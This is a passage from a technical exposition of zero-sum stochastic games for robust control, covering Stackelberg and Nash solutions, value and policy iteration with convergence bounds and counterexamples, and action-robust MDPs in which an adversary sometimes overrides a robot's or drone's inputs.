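If the adversary randomised in state $s$, the controller would get a weighted average of the sums for the individual actions $u_A$, and no average is lower than its smallest term. The adversary can therefore pick one minimising action in each state and use it every time. A planner only has to search the adversary's pure stationary policies to find the worst case for a given controller policy.

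A pure best response need not belong to a Nash equilibrium. When the controller uses channel A with probability 0.4, jamming A is a best response, and the two policies together form a Stackelberg equilibrium as Niu and Clark define it. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because a controller that knew the adversary would jam A would switch to B and get 0.6. The controller's optimal policy is the same in the Stackelberg and Nash settings. If an algorithm also returns a pure adversary policy, that policy is one harmful reply to the controller's, and the controller should not assume that a real adversary will use it.

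### When the order does matter

The minimax argument relies on the controller being able to randomise. Suppose the drone's radio can use any frequency on a scale from −1 to 1, and the quality of the link is $(u-a)^2$, where $u$ is the drone's frequency and $a$ is the jammer's. If the controller commits first to a single frequency, the jammer copies it and the quality is 0. If the jammer commits first, its best choice is the middle of the scale, and the drone then picks either end and the quality is 1. Because these two values differ, no pair of single frequencies is a Nash equilibrium.

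The gap arises because the reward has the wrong shape. For pure policies to be enough, it should be concave in the controller's action, so that a compromise between two actions does at least as well as the average of the two. Here a compromise does worse, since the middle of the scale is the easiest frequency for the jammer to stay close to. If the controller can randomise between the two ends, its average result is

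$$\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12(1+a)^2 = 1+a^2,$$

which is at least 1 wherever the jammer goes, and the order of commitment stops mattering again.

Some controllers can't randomise, or their designers don't want them to. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) studies discounted games in which each player's policy assigns one action to each state, chosen from a continuous range. A Nash equilibrium may not exist when the payoffs are not convex-concave (that is, concave in the controller's action and convex in the adversary's, if the controller maximises). A Stackelberg equilibrium in stationary policies still exists if the payoffs are bounded and continuous, the action ranges are closed and bounded, and the adversary always has at least one action available.

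Their proof resembles Shapley's. They update an estimate of every state's value by letting the leader choose an action and the follower reply to it. Each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single set of values. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the error is below $\epsilon$ after

$$k \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{r_{\max}}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

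updates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.01, 70 updates are enough. A single update may be hard to compute, though. Goktas and colleagues note that without further assumptions on the payoffs it is an NP-hard problem.

Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald describe a leader who announces its whole policy in advance, while Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, describe a follower who sees the leader's action at each step. These are the same game when the leader's policy is pure, because anyone who knows the policy and the state also knows the current action. This may be why the two meanings of "Stackelberg" are easy to confuse.

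The order of moves can also matter when the controller's choice changes what the adversary is able to do. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives a small example. One player picks $x \in [-1, 1]$ to minimize the cost $x^2+y+1$, and the other picks $y \in [-1, 1]$ to maximize it. Whoever moves second must keep $x+y \le 0$.

Here the controller is the first player. If it moves first, it picks $x = 1/2$, which adds 1/4 to the cost but forces the adversary down to $y = -1/2$, for a total of 3/4. If the adversary moves first, it picks $y = 1$, the controller's only option is $x = -1$, and the cost is 3. The controller therefore does much better by moving first. If each player's options did not depend on the other's move, the controller would always do at least as well by moving second.

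Reach-avoid problems, in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, can have the same structure if the obstacles belong to an opponent. In Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald's model, the follower's options may depend on the leader's action, so the minimax theorem does not guarantee that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions agree. In their experiments, the policies they trained for the Stackelberg game reached the target and avoided obstacles better than those for the Nash game.

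Input overrides have this structure whenever the adversary can replace a command $u_C$ only with something from a feasible set $B(s,u_C)$, as in McMahan and colleagues' model. An adversary that chooses without seeing $u_C$ can't ensure that its override lies in this set, so a concurrent version of the model has to specify what happens when it doesn't. If the receiver discards such an override and carries out the original command, the adversary can attempt any override at any time, and its options no longer depend on $u_C$. In a finite discounted game, the controller can then again announce its randomised policy without lowering the value it can guarantee.

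## Value iteration when the adversary replies optimally

In a discounted game, the true values satisfy Shapley's condition that each state's value equals the value of its table, whose entries are immediate reward plus discounted successor value. Because the planner needs the true values to fill in these tables, value iteration starts from a guess. The planner fills in the tables using the guess, replaces the guess with the tables' values, and repeats.

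### One update

From here on, $v$ stands for any estimate of the states' values and $v^*$ for the true ones. For each state $s$ the planner fills in the table $Q_v(s,u,a)$, the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected estimate for the next state, for every controller action $u$ and adversary action $a$. It then replaces $v(s)$ with the value of this table,

$$(Fv)(s) = \max_{x}\,\min_{a}\,\sum_u x(u)\,Q_v(s,u,a),$$

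where $x$ is a list of probabilities for the controller's actions. The minimum is the adversary's best reply to $x$, which can be pure. Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, notes that the entries of the table don't depend on either player's mixture. Each update therefore solves an ordinary one-shot game in every state.

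If the first guess is zero everywhere, the estimate after $k$ updates is the exact value of a game that stops after $k$ steps. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) describes Bellman's 1957 algorithm for MDPs in the same way. It calls Bellman's algorithm the first for stochastic games, although Shapley had published the two-player update in 1953.

### Finding the controller's mixture

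There are infinitely many mixtures $x$, but the planner can find the best one with a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & z\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_u x(u)\,Q_v(s,u,a)\ge z \quad\text{for every } a,\\ & \sum_u x(u)=1,\qquad x(u)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } u.\end{aligned}$$

Each adversary action adds one constraint, and together the constraints ensure that the controller gets at least $z$ whatever the adversary does. The largest feasible $z$ is the value of the table. For the drone that sends a command on channel A with probability $p$ while an adversary jams one channel, the constraints are $0.6(1-p)\ge z$ and $0.9p\ge z$. The solution is $p=0.4$ and $z=0.36$, as before.

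Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, study how many operations these computations take ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game). With $n$ states, $A$ controller actions and $B$ adversary actions, where $A \ge B$, filling in the tables takes on the order of $n^2AB$ operations. Each update requires one linear program per state, and solving all $n$ of them to within $\delta$ takes on the order of $n(A+B)^{1.5}A^2\log(1/\delta)$ operations.

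If the adversary sees each command before it replies, the controller can use a pure action. The planner finds the smallest entry in each row of the table and picks the row where this entry is largest, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program.

### The matching robot

Take the robot that advances when the two players' choices match, with a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the choices differ, the robot stays where it is, and its prospects are worth $0.9v$:

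| | Adversary: *move* | Adversary: *stay* |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: *move* | 1 | 0.9v |
| Controller: *stay* | 0.9v | 1 |

A fair coin gives the controller the average of the two entries against either column, and the adversary can hold the controller to that average with a coin of its own. The update is therefore

$$v \leftarrow \frac{1+0.9v}{2}.$$

| Updates | Estimate | Last change | Distance from the true value |
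|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.902 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.908 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

The estimate converges to the solution of $v=(1+0.9v)/2$, which is $1/1.1$, or about 0.909. The policy is optimal long before the estimate converges, because the coin is already the best mixture in the first table, when the estimate is still zero.

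### Why the estimates converge

Let $\lVert v-w\rVert$ be the largest difference between two estimates $v$ and $w$ across all states. Value iteration converges because each update multiplies this distance by at most $\gamma$.

Suppose two tables $Q$ and $Q'$ differ by at most $c$ in every entry. Replacing $Q$ with $Q'$ then changes any weighted average of the entries by at most $c$, so the controller's best mixture for $Q$ gets at least the value of $Q$ minus $c$ in the game $Q'$. The value of $Q'$ is therefore at least the value of $Q$ minus $c$. Swapping the tables gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most $c$.

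Now compare the tables for $v$ and $w$ in one state. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\lvert Q_v(s,u,a)-Q_w(s,u,a)\rvert = \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}Pr(s,u,a,s')\big(v(s')-w(s')\big)\Big| \le \gamma\lVert v-w\rVert.$$

Taking $c=\gamma\lVert v-w\rVert$ gives

$$\lVert Fv-Fw\rVert \le \gamma\lVert v-w\rVert.$$

A map with this property is a contraction. It cannot have two fixed points, because the distance $d$ between them would satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which forces $d=0$. It does have one, because successive changes shrink at least as fast as $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, so the estimates settle down to a limit, and the update leaves that limit unchanged. This fixed point is $v^*$. After $k$ updates from any starting guess $v_0$,

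$$\lVert v_k-v^*\rVert \le \gamma^k\lVert v_0-v^*\rVert.$$

Bertsekas's version of the proof does not use the minimax theorem, so it also covers games in which the order of moves matters.

Each update multiplies the robot's error by 0.45 rather than 0.9, because half the time the robot arrives and the game ends. The planner can't generally rely on the game ending early. The formula from Goktas and colleagues, which gave 70 updates for an error of 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9$, gives 922 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 11,513 at $\gamma=0.999$.

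The planner usually has to settle for an approximation. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, explains that the value of a game may lie outside the number system of its rewards and probabilities, so no finite series of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can be expected to produce it. Suppose a drone can send one command and an adversary can jam once. At each step, the drone sends or waits while the adversary jams or stays idle. The drone earns 1 if it sends while the adversary is idle, or waits while the adversary jams. It earns 0 if the adversary jams the command, and if neither player acts, they face the same choice again. The value satisfies $v = 1/(2-\gamma v)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this gives $v=(1-\sqrt{0.1})/0.9$, or about 0.76, which is irrational even though every number in the game's description is rational.

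### When to stop

The planner doesn't know $v^*$, so it cannot measure its error directly. It can measure how much the next update changes the estimate, $\psi(v)=\lVert Fv-v\rVert$, which is called the Bellman residual. By the triangle inequality and the contraction,

$$\lVert v-v^*\rVert \le \lVert v-Fv\rVert+\lVert Fv-Fv^*\rVert \le \psi(v)+\gamma\lVert v-v^*\rVert,$$

so $\lVert v-v^*\rVert\le\psi(v)/(1-\gamma)$. One more update multiplies this bound by $\gamma$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, the planner can therefore stop as soon as

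$$\lVert v_{k+1}-v_k\rVert \le \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

and keep $v_{k+1}$. For the robot and $\varepsilon=0.01$ the threshold is 0.0011, which the changes first meet at the ninth update. The estimate was already close enough after the sixth.

*Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (van der Wal, 1981) gives sharper bounds that use the sign of the changes and the chance that play continues. For the robot, the discounted chance of continuing is 0.45 under the mixtures from the first table. The first update adds 0.5, so all later updates together add $0.5\,(0.45+0.45^2+\dots)=0.409$. The upper and lower bounds both equal 0.909 after one update.

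A cautious planner can start with $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. This is the lowest possible total, so the estimates never fall from one update to the next and never exceed the true values. Playing the mixtures from the tables for $v_k$ guarantees at least $v_{k+1}(s)$ from every state $s$, so the planner can rely on its estimate even if it has to stop early.

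### Acting on an estimate

Once it has an estimate $v$, the planner turns it into a policy by using the best mixture for $Q_v$ in each state. This is the greedy policy. Call it $\mu$, and let $w_\mu(s)$ be its worst-case reward, which the adversary's best response brings about. If $v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$, then $w_\mu$ falls short of $v^*$ by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

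To prove this, let $F_\mu$ be the update in which the controller's mixture is fixed at $\mu$ and only the adversary optimises:

$$(F_\mu v)(s)=\min_a\sum_u\mu(s,u)\,Q_v(s,u,a).$$

It is a contraction with factor $\gamma$ for the same reason as $F$, and its fixed point is $w_\mu$. Since $\mu$ is the best mixture for the tables of $v$, the two updates agree at $v$, so $F_\mu v=Fv$. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}\lVert v^*-w_\mu\rVert &\le \lVert Fv^*-Fv\rVert+\lVert F_\mu v-F_\mu w_\mu\rVert\\ &\le \gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\lVert v-w_\mu\rVert\\ &\le \gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\big(\varepsilon+\lVert v^*-w_\mu\rVert\big),\end{aligned}$$

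and solving for $\lVert v^*-w_\mu\rVert$ gives the bound.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a drone can land, after which nothing happens, or hover for another step with a reward of $-0.18$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Landing at once is best, so the hovering and landed states both have a true value of 0. If their estimated values are instead $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, landing appears to be worth $0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.09$, and hovering appears to be worth $-0.18+0.9\times0.1=-0.09$. Because the two are tied, a greedy policy may hover at every step, for a discounted total of $-1.8$. The formula gives exactly this loss, $2\times0.9\times0.1/0.1=1.8$. It is 18 times the error in the estimates because the drone repeats the same mistake at every step.

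Badger and colleagues state a similar bound in terms of the residual, which the planner can compute. Both $w_\mu$ and $v^*$ lie within $\gamma\psi(v)/(1-\gamma)$ of $Fv$, so the loss is at most $2\gamma\psi(v)/(1-\gamma)$. Converting the residual into a distance and then applying the earlier formula would give a bound $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large.

Either bound can be very loose. After one update the robot's residual is 0.225, which bounds the loss at 4.05, more than the robot could ever earn. The actual loss is zero, because the policy is already to flip a fair coin.

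Errors in the linear programs also add up. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) show in the longer version of their paper that if each program is accurate only to within $\delta$, the measured residual is not guaranteed to fall below $2(1+\gamma)\delta/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee a final error of at most 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$, their method needs $\delta$ below about $1.3\times10^{-7}$.

### Policy iteration with the adversary's full reply

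Value iteration solves a table in every state and uses the result to look only one step further ahead. Policy iteration makes more use of each set of solved tables. For an MDP, it solves a system of linear equations to find the current policy's exact long-run reward from each state, switches to the greedy policy for those rewards, and repeats.

In a game, the long-run reward also depends on what the adversary does. Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method computes the adversary's full best response in each round:

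1. Fix the controller's policy $\mu_k$ and solve the adversary's MDP, which gives the worst-case reward $w_k$.
2. Fill in the tables with $w_k$ and take the best mixture in each state as $\mu_{k+1}$.

The worst-case reward never falls from one round to the next. Choosing the best mixture does at least as well in each table as keeping the old one, so $Fw_k\ge F_{\mu_k}w_k=w_k$. The new policy attains $Fw_k$ if the estimate after one step is $w_k$, and applying $F_{\mu_{k+1}}$ again and again can only raise the result further. Therefore

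$$w_k \le Fw_k \le w_{k+1} \le v^*.$$

Each round makes at least as much progress as one update of value iteration from the same point, so the error again shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$. The current policy also guarantees the reward $w_k$ in every round. If the matching robot's controller starts by choosing *move* with probability 0.6, the adversary's best response is always to stay, and $w_0=0.4/(1-0.9\times0.6)=0.870$. The tables then give the fair coin as the next policy, and $w_1=0.909$ is exact.

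According to Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2018), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, Hoffman and Karp proved convergence for a class of undiscounted games, and Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair did so for discounted ones. Hansen and colleagues prove that without a discount, the number of rounds the method needs may grow doubly exponentially for reachability objectives.

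The drawback is that each round requires solving an entire MDP. Van der Wal describes a compromise in which the planner keeps one player's mixture fixed and runs only $\lambda$ updates for the other. With $\lambda=1$ this is value iteration, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches Hoffman and Karp's method. He credits Rothblum with a proof that the compromise converges for every $\lambda$.

Badger and colleagues call the full method's worst-case running time polynomial, but the result they cite, by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, is about turn-based games with a constant discount factor. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) studies a version for turn-based games that changes one action per round, picking the one with the largest immediate gain. The opponent replies optimally after each change. The paper shows that when the discount factor is not held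 constant, no polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone limits the number of rounds, even if all moves are deterministic. In its ten-state example with $\gamma=0.99$, the method drops an action in the first round and brings it back in the third.

### Why a one-step reply can cycle

In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that needs less computation. Solving the tables gives a mixture for each player, and their method evaluates this pair as if both players would use it forever, which requires solving only a system of linear equations. But the adversary's mixture is its best reply for one step, assuming the current estimate is correct for everything afterwards, so it may not be a best response to the controller's policy over the whole game.

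Van der Wal gives a game in which this method never settles. It has one state in which the players have a choice, and play ends when they leave it. With a discount factor of 3/4, the game is:

| | Adversary plays 1 | Adversary plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller plays 1 | reward 3, play continues | reward 6, play continues with probability 1/3 |
| Controller plays 2 | reward 2, play continues | reward 1, play continues |

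Van der Wal uses random stopping instead of a discount factor, which is equivalent. The true value is 8. The controller plays 1, the adversary plays 2, and the total is $6/(1-\tfrac14)=8$, where $\tfrac14$ is the discounted chance of continuing.

Starting from an estimate of 0, the method proceeds as follows. Each table lists the controller's first row and then its second.

| Estimate | Table | Solution of the table | Reward if both keep to it |
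|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6 / 2, 1 | both play 1 | 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12 |
| 12 | 12, 9 / 11, 10 | both play 2 | 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 |
| 4 | 6, 7 / 5, 4 | both play 1 | 12 |

The estimates then alternate between 12 and 4 forever. When the estimate is 0, the adversary prefers to concede 3 rather than 6, because continuing the game appears to add nothing to the total. Evaluating this choice as if it were repeated at every step gives a total of 12, although the adversary could concede 6 once or twice and probably end the game. When the estimate is 12, continuing appears so valuable that the controller gives up immediate reward to keep the game going. It chooses action 2, which earns only 1 per step, for a total of 4.

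A graph of the update explains the cycle. In this game

$$F(v)=\begin{cases}3+\tfrac34v & \text{if } v\le 6,\\[2pt] 6+\tfrac14v & \text{if } 6\le v\le 10,\\[2pt] 1+\tfrac34v & \text{if } v\ge 10.\end{cases}$$

The method extends the straight piece of $F$ at the current estimate until it meets the line $F(v)=v$, and uses that point as the next estimate. This is Newton's method for solving $v=F(v)$. The piece below 6 leads to 12, the piece above 10 leads to 4, and the middle piece leads to the solution, 8. The method therefore finds the solution in one round from any start strictly between 6 and 10, but cycles between 12 and 4 from any start below 6 or above 10.

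Bertsekas explains why this doesn't happen with a single player. If that player maximises, each component of the update is a maximum of straight lines, so its slope never decreases and Newton's method converges. With an adversary, the update combines maxima and minima. Here the slope falls from 3/4 to 1/4 and then rises again, so $F$ is neither convex nor concave.

On the same game, value iteration starting from 0 gives 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73, 7.93 and so on, converging to 8. Hoffman and Karp's method starts from the controller's first action, computes the adversary's full best response, and finds the value 8 immediately.

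Stopping the cycle partway through also gives misleading values. When the reported value is 12, the controller's policy is to play 1, which is optimal but guarantees only 8. When the reported value is 4, the policy is to play 2, which guarantees only 4, as reported. A user who chose the policy with the higher reported value would get the optimal one by luck, but would expect 50% more than it guarantees.

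Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak had proved convergence only under a restrictive condition. Van der Wal notes that a discount factor below 1/3 is enough, but planners normally use much higher values. Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair claimed in 1973 that the method always converges, but the cycle disproves this. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm*, still list whether the method converges for some broad class of games as an open question.

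### Faster methods that still converge

Researchers kept working on the method that needs less computation because it is very fast when it converges. In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski tried to stop the cycling with smaller steps. Their algorithm moves from the old estimate towards the new one, and shortens the step until the sum of squared changes $\sum_s\big((Fv)(s)-v(s)\big)^2$ falls by enough. They published a proof that this algorithm always converges, but Badger and colleagues show that it sometimes fails to.

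Their counterexample has three states and $\gamma=0.6$, and only the adversary has a choice. From state 1, it moves the game to either state 2, which gives a reward of $-1/2$ at every step forever, or state 3, which gives $+1/2$. When all estimates are zero, the two moves look equally good to the adversary, and the algorithm may pick state 3. Any step in the resulting direction, however short, lowers the estimate for state 2 and raises the one for state 3. The adversary then prefers state 2, and the sum of squares increases, so the algorithm keeps shortening the step forever and never updates its estimates.

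If the algorithm had broken the tie the other way, it would have reached the exact answer in one full step. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's original method also solves this game, because it takes the full step anyway and corrects the adversary's choice in the next round.

Badger and colleagues propose a safeguard called Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI). It evaluates the pair of mixtures as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak do, then checks the residual of the result. If the residual is at most $\gamma$ times the old one, RCPI accepts the new estimate. If the residual is larger but ordinary updates would bring it down far enough within a user-set limit of $m$, RCPI carries them out. Otherwise it discards the evaluation and makes one ordinary update from the old estimate. Every round therefore reduces the residual by at least a factor of $\gamma$ (apart from the error in the linear programs),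 and RCPI needs no more rounds than the worst-case bound for value iteration.

On van der Wal's game with $m=0$, RCPI accepts the jump from 0 to 12 because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the jump from 12 to 4 because the residual would still be 2, and makes an ordinary update to 10 instead. It reaches 8 at most two rounds later.

The table gives median running times in seconds on the paper's larger problems, with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The last three columns are for robust MDPs, in which the adversary chooses transition probabilities from an allowed set.

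| Method | Random games | Inventory | Gambler's ruin | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI, m = 0 | 2.3 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 23.7 |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 2.3 | 87.2 | 54.3 | 23.6 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 2.4 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 23.3 |
| Value iteration | 253.0 | 23,629.6 | 106.6 | 145.2 |

RCPI is about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the random games and about 270 times as fast on the inventory problems, where value iteration took six and a half hours. It is only twice as fast on the gambler's problem. In that problem, a reward comes at the end of a long chain of states, so exact evaluations waste time until the reward has affected the values of states earlier in the chain.

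The paper says that RCPI beats other convergent algorithms by "several orders of magnitude", which is more than these medians support. It tests Hoffman and Karp's method only on the smaller problems, where the median on random games was 0.5 seconds, against 0.3 for RCPI. The medians also don't show when the unsafe methods fail. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method matches RCPI in every column, yet the paper reports that it got stuck in a cycle on the inventory problems. The safeguard adds almost no running time, so there is little reason to omit it.

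Bertsekas avoids the cycle differently, by splitting each step of the game in two and keeping separate estimates for the moment before the controller picks its mixture and the moment before the adversary replies to it. A scaling factor spreads the discount over both halves, so each is a contraction. Convergence then doesn't depend on the policies improving from round to round, and different processors can update different states at different times.

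### The guaranteed floor

Suppose the planner has an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true values and uses the greedy policy $\mu$. Then for every starting state $s$ and every adversary policy $\tau$ in the model,

$$J_\gamma(s;\mu,\tau)\;\ge\; w_\mu(s)\;\ge\; v^*(s)-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality gives a lower bound on the controller's reward that holds even if the adversary knows $\mu$, randomises or uses the whole history of play. The second limits how far this bound can fall below the best lower bound that any policy could guarantee. To find the exact worst-case reward under $\mu$, a planner can solve the adversary's MDP once more with $\mu$ fixed, and should report that value rather than its initial estimate.

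The floor applies to the average discounted reward, so a single flight can still end worse. It also covers only the adversary actions included in the model. *A Moving-Horizon Hybrid Stochastic Game for Secure Control of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) uses a stochastic game to switch a plant between controllers and attack detectors, and states that its design does not ensure performance under attacks outside the game's action space.

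An adversary that is weaker than the model assumes, because it has fewer actions or plays badly, can't push the reward below the floor. The reward may stay the same, as it does for the matching robot, which earns 0.909 on average against every adversary by flipping its coin. It may also rise, as in van der Wal's game, where a controller that always plays 1 is guaranteed at least 8 on average but gets 12 if the adversary also always plays 1.

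## An adversary that takes over only some of the time

If an adversary can replace every input, the controller has nothing to plan. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study a weaker adversary. At each step, the machine executes the controller's input with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's input with probability $\alpha$. They call this model a probabilistic action-robust MDP and suggest using it to represent sudden interruptions, such as someone pushing a robot.

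### Why the maximum and the minimum separate

Both players choose from the same list of inputs, so the game's transition function is a weighted average of the machine's own probabilities:

$$Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s') = (1-\alpha)\,P(s,u_C,s')+\alpha\,P(s,u_A,s').$$

The expected reward is the same weighted average of $r(s,u_C)$ and $r(s,u_A)$. Let

$$Q_v(s,u)=r(s,u)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,u,s')\,v(s')$$

be the expected result when the machine executes $u$ in state $s$ and the estimate $v$ is right about everything afterwards. The entry in the table for $u_C$ and $u_A$ is then $(1-\alpha)Q_v(s,u_C)+\alpha Q_v(s,u_A)$. The first term depends only on the controller's choice and the second only on the adversary's, so the update becomes

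$$(Fv)(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_u Q_v(s,u)+\alpha\min_a Q_v(s,a).$$

The true values are the solution of $v=Fv$, which is the Bellman equation for this model.

Changing the column shifts every row of the table by the same amount, so, unlike in most games, the same row is best against every column. The controller therefore gains nothing by randomizing, and the adversary gains nothing by seeing the controller's command. With $m$ inputs, the planner only has to find the largest and smallest of $m$ numbers instead of solving a linear program for an $m\times m$ table. The update is still a contraction, so value iteration converges as before.

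The separation holds within a single step. Both terms use the same $v$, which accounts for later overrides, so the robust policy can differ from the best policy for an undisturbed machine.

Raising $\alpha$ moves weight from a maximum to a minimum, so it cannot raise the value. For the same reason, a policy that guarantees some reward at one $\alpha$ guarantees at least as much at every smaller $\alpha$.

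Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove the corresponding equation for games of $H$ steps, then consider a controller that has to learn $P$ over repeated episodes. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every value. The controller acts on the upper estimates and a simulated adversary acts on the lower ones. With high probability, the gap between the upper and lower estimates at the starting state bounds how far the current policy is from optimal.

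With $S$ states, $A$ inputs and a small target error $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better even for an ordinary MDP, so protection against this adversary requires almost no extra data. Algorithms for general two-player games need $A$ or $H^2$ times as many episodes.

One test by Liu and colleagues uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns with a cliff along the bottom. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the robot to the start. The shortest path passes through ten cells beside the cliff. If an override pushes the robot down with probability 0.2 at each step, the robot gets past all ten without a fall only 11% of the time. They trained one policy with $\alpha=0.2$ and another without an adversary. The policy trained with $\alpha=0.2$ received much more reward overall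 across their tests with disturbed actions.

### A short route and a safe one

Suppose an operator can start a robot on either of two routes to the same target. The robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.95. One route is a ledge two steps long, where any override sends the robot over the edge and it receives no reward. The other is a conveyor belt that carries the robot to the target in four steps, regardless of its inputs.

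From the second cell of the ledge, the robot arrives with probability $1-\alpha$, so that cell is worth $1-\alpha$. The first cell is worth $(1-\alpha)\times0.95(1-\alpha)$. On the belt the maximum and the minimum are equal, and only the discount matters. The two routes are therefore worth

$$v_{\text{ledge}}=0.95\,(1-\alpha)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{belt}}=0.95^3.$$

The belt is better when $(1-\alpha)^2<0.95^2$, which means when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.05.

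| Probability of an override, α | Ledge | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 0.912 | 0.857 |
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.10 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| 0.20 | 0.608 | 0.857 |

More generally, a safe detour of $d$ extra steps is better than a route with $k$ exposed steps when $(1-\alpha)^k<\gamma^d$. Without a discount ($\gamma=1$), the detour is better for every $\alpha$ above zero.

The threshold changes if the robot picks its route at a junction where an override can already send it over the edge. Suppose both routes start in that cell and still take two and four steps. An override at the first step is then equally likely and equally harmful whichever route the controller chooses, so it does not affect the comparison. The controller compares $0.95(1-\alpha)$ for the ledge with $0.95^3$ for the belt, and the belt is better only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.0975. A planner that counted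 the first override only against the ledge would switch to the belt at too low a value of $\alpha$.

### Mixing the two inputs

In Tessler and colleagues' second model, the noisy action-robust MDP, the machine executes the weighted mix $(1-\alpha)u_C+\alpha u_A$ at every step. This requires inputs that can be averaged, such as motor forces between −1 and 1. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the controller sends 1 while the adversary sends −1, the motor receives 0.8. Tessler and colleagues suggest this model for a constant interfering force, such as extra weight on a robot.

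The table's entry is now $Q_v\big(s,(1-\alpha)u_C+\alpha u_A\big)$, which in general doesn't split into one term for each player. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a game that has one state and a reward equal to the square of the executed input. If the controller always sends 1, the adversary sends −1 and the reward is $(1-2\alpha)^2$, for $\alpha$ up to 1/2. No other pure policy does better. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin between 1 and −1, its average reward against an adversary input $a$ is

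$$\tfrac12\big(1-\alpha+\alpha a\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-\alpha)+\alpha a\big)^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2a^2.$$

This is at least $(1-\alpha)^2$ whatever the adversary does. The coin guarantees 0.81 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.25 at $\alpha=0.5$, while the best pure policy guarantees 0.64 and 0. The adversary can weaken a push only if it knows the push's direction, which the coin hides.

Randomising the command does not help the controller if $Q_v$ is concave in the executed input, or if the adversary sees the command before acting. Similarly, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), robust MDPs may require a randomised policy only if the adversary moves without seeing the action.

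The separation can return for additive overrides in continuous time. In Lutter and colleagues' model, the state changes at the rate $a(x)+B(x)(u+\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the override, and the controller pays a cost $g(u)$ for the command it sends. Over a very short time, the value changes in proportion to its slope $\nabla V$. The controller therefore maximises $\nabla V^{\mathsf T}B(x)u-g(u)$ while the adversary minimises $\nabla V^{\mathsf T}B(x)\xi$, and neither expression contains the other player's choice. If the length of $\xi$ is at most $c$, the worst override is

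$$\xi=-c\,\frac{B(x)^{\mathsf T}\nabla V}{\lVert B(x)^{\mathsf T}\nabla V\rVert}.$$

Lutter and colleagues compute both players' choices directly from this slope, so their version of value iteration needs no search over inputs. The result depends on the cost being a function of the command. In the game with the squared reward, the payoff is a function of the executed input instead, so the terms don't separate.

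### Learning a policy with neural networks

A simulated walking robot may have 17 sensor readings and six motors, all continuous, so a planner cannot list its states in a table. Tessler and colleagues use three neural networks instead. The actor is the controller's policy and maps each state to an input. The second network is the adversary's policy. The third, the critic, estimates $Q(s,u)$, the long-run reward from executing $u$ in $s$. Their method builds on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard method for training an actor and a critic together.

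Training repeats three steps:

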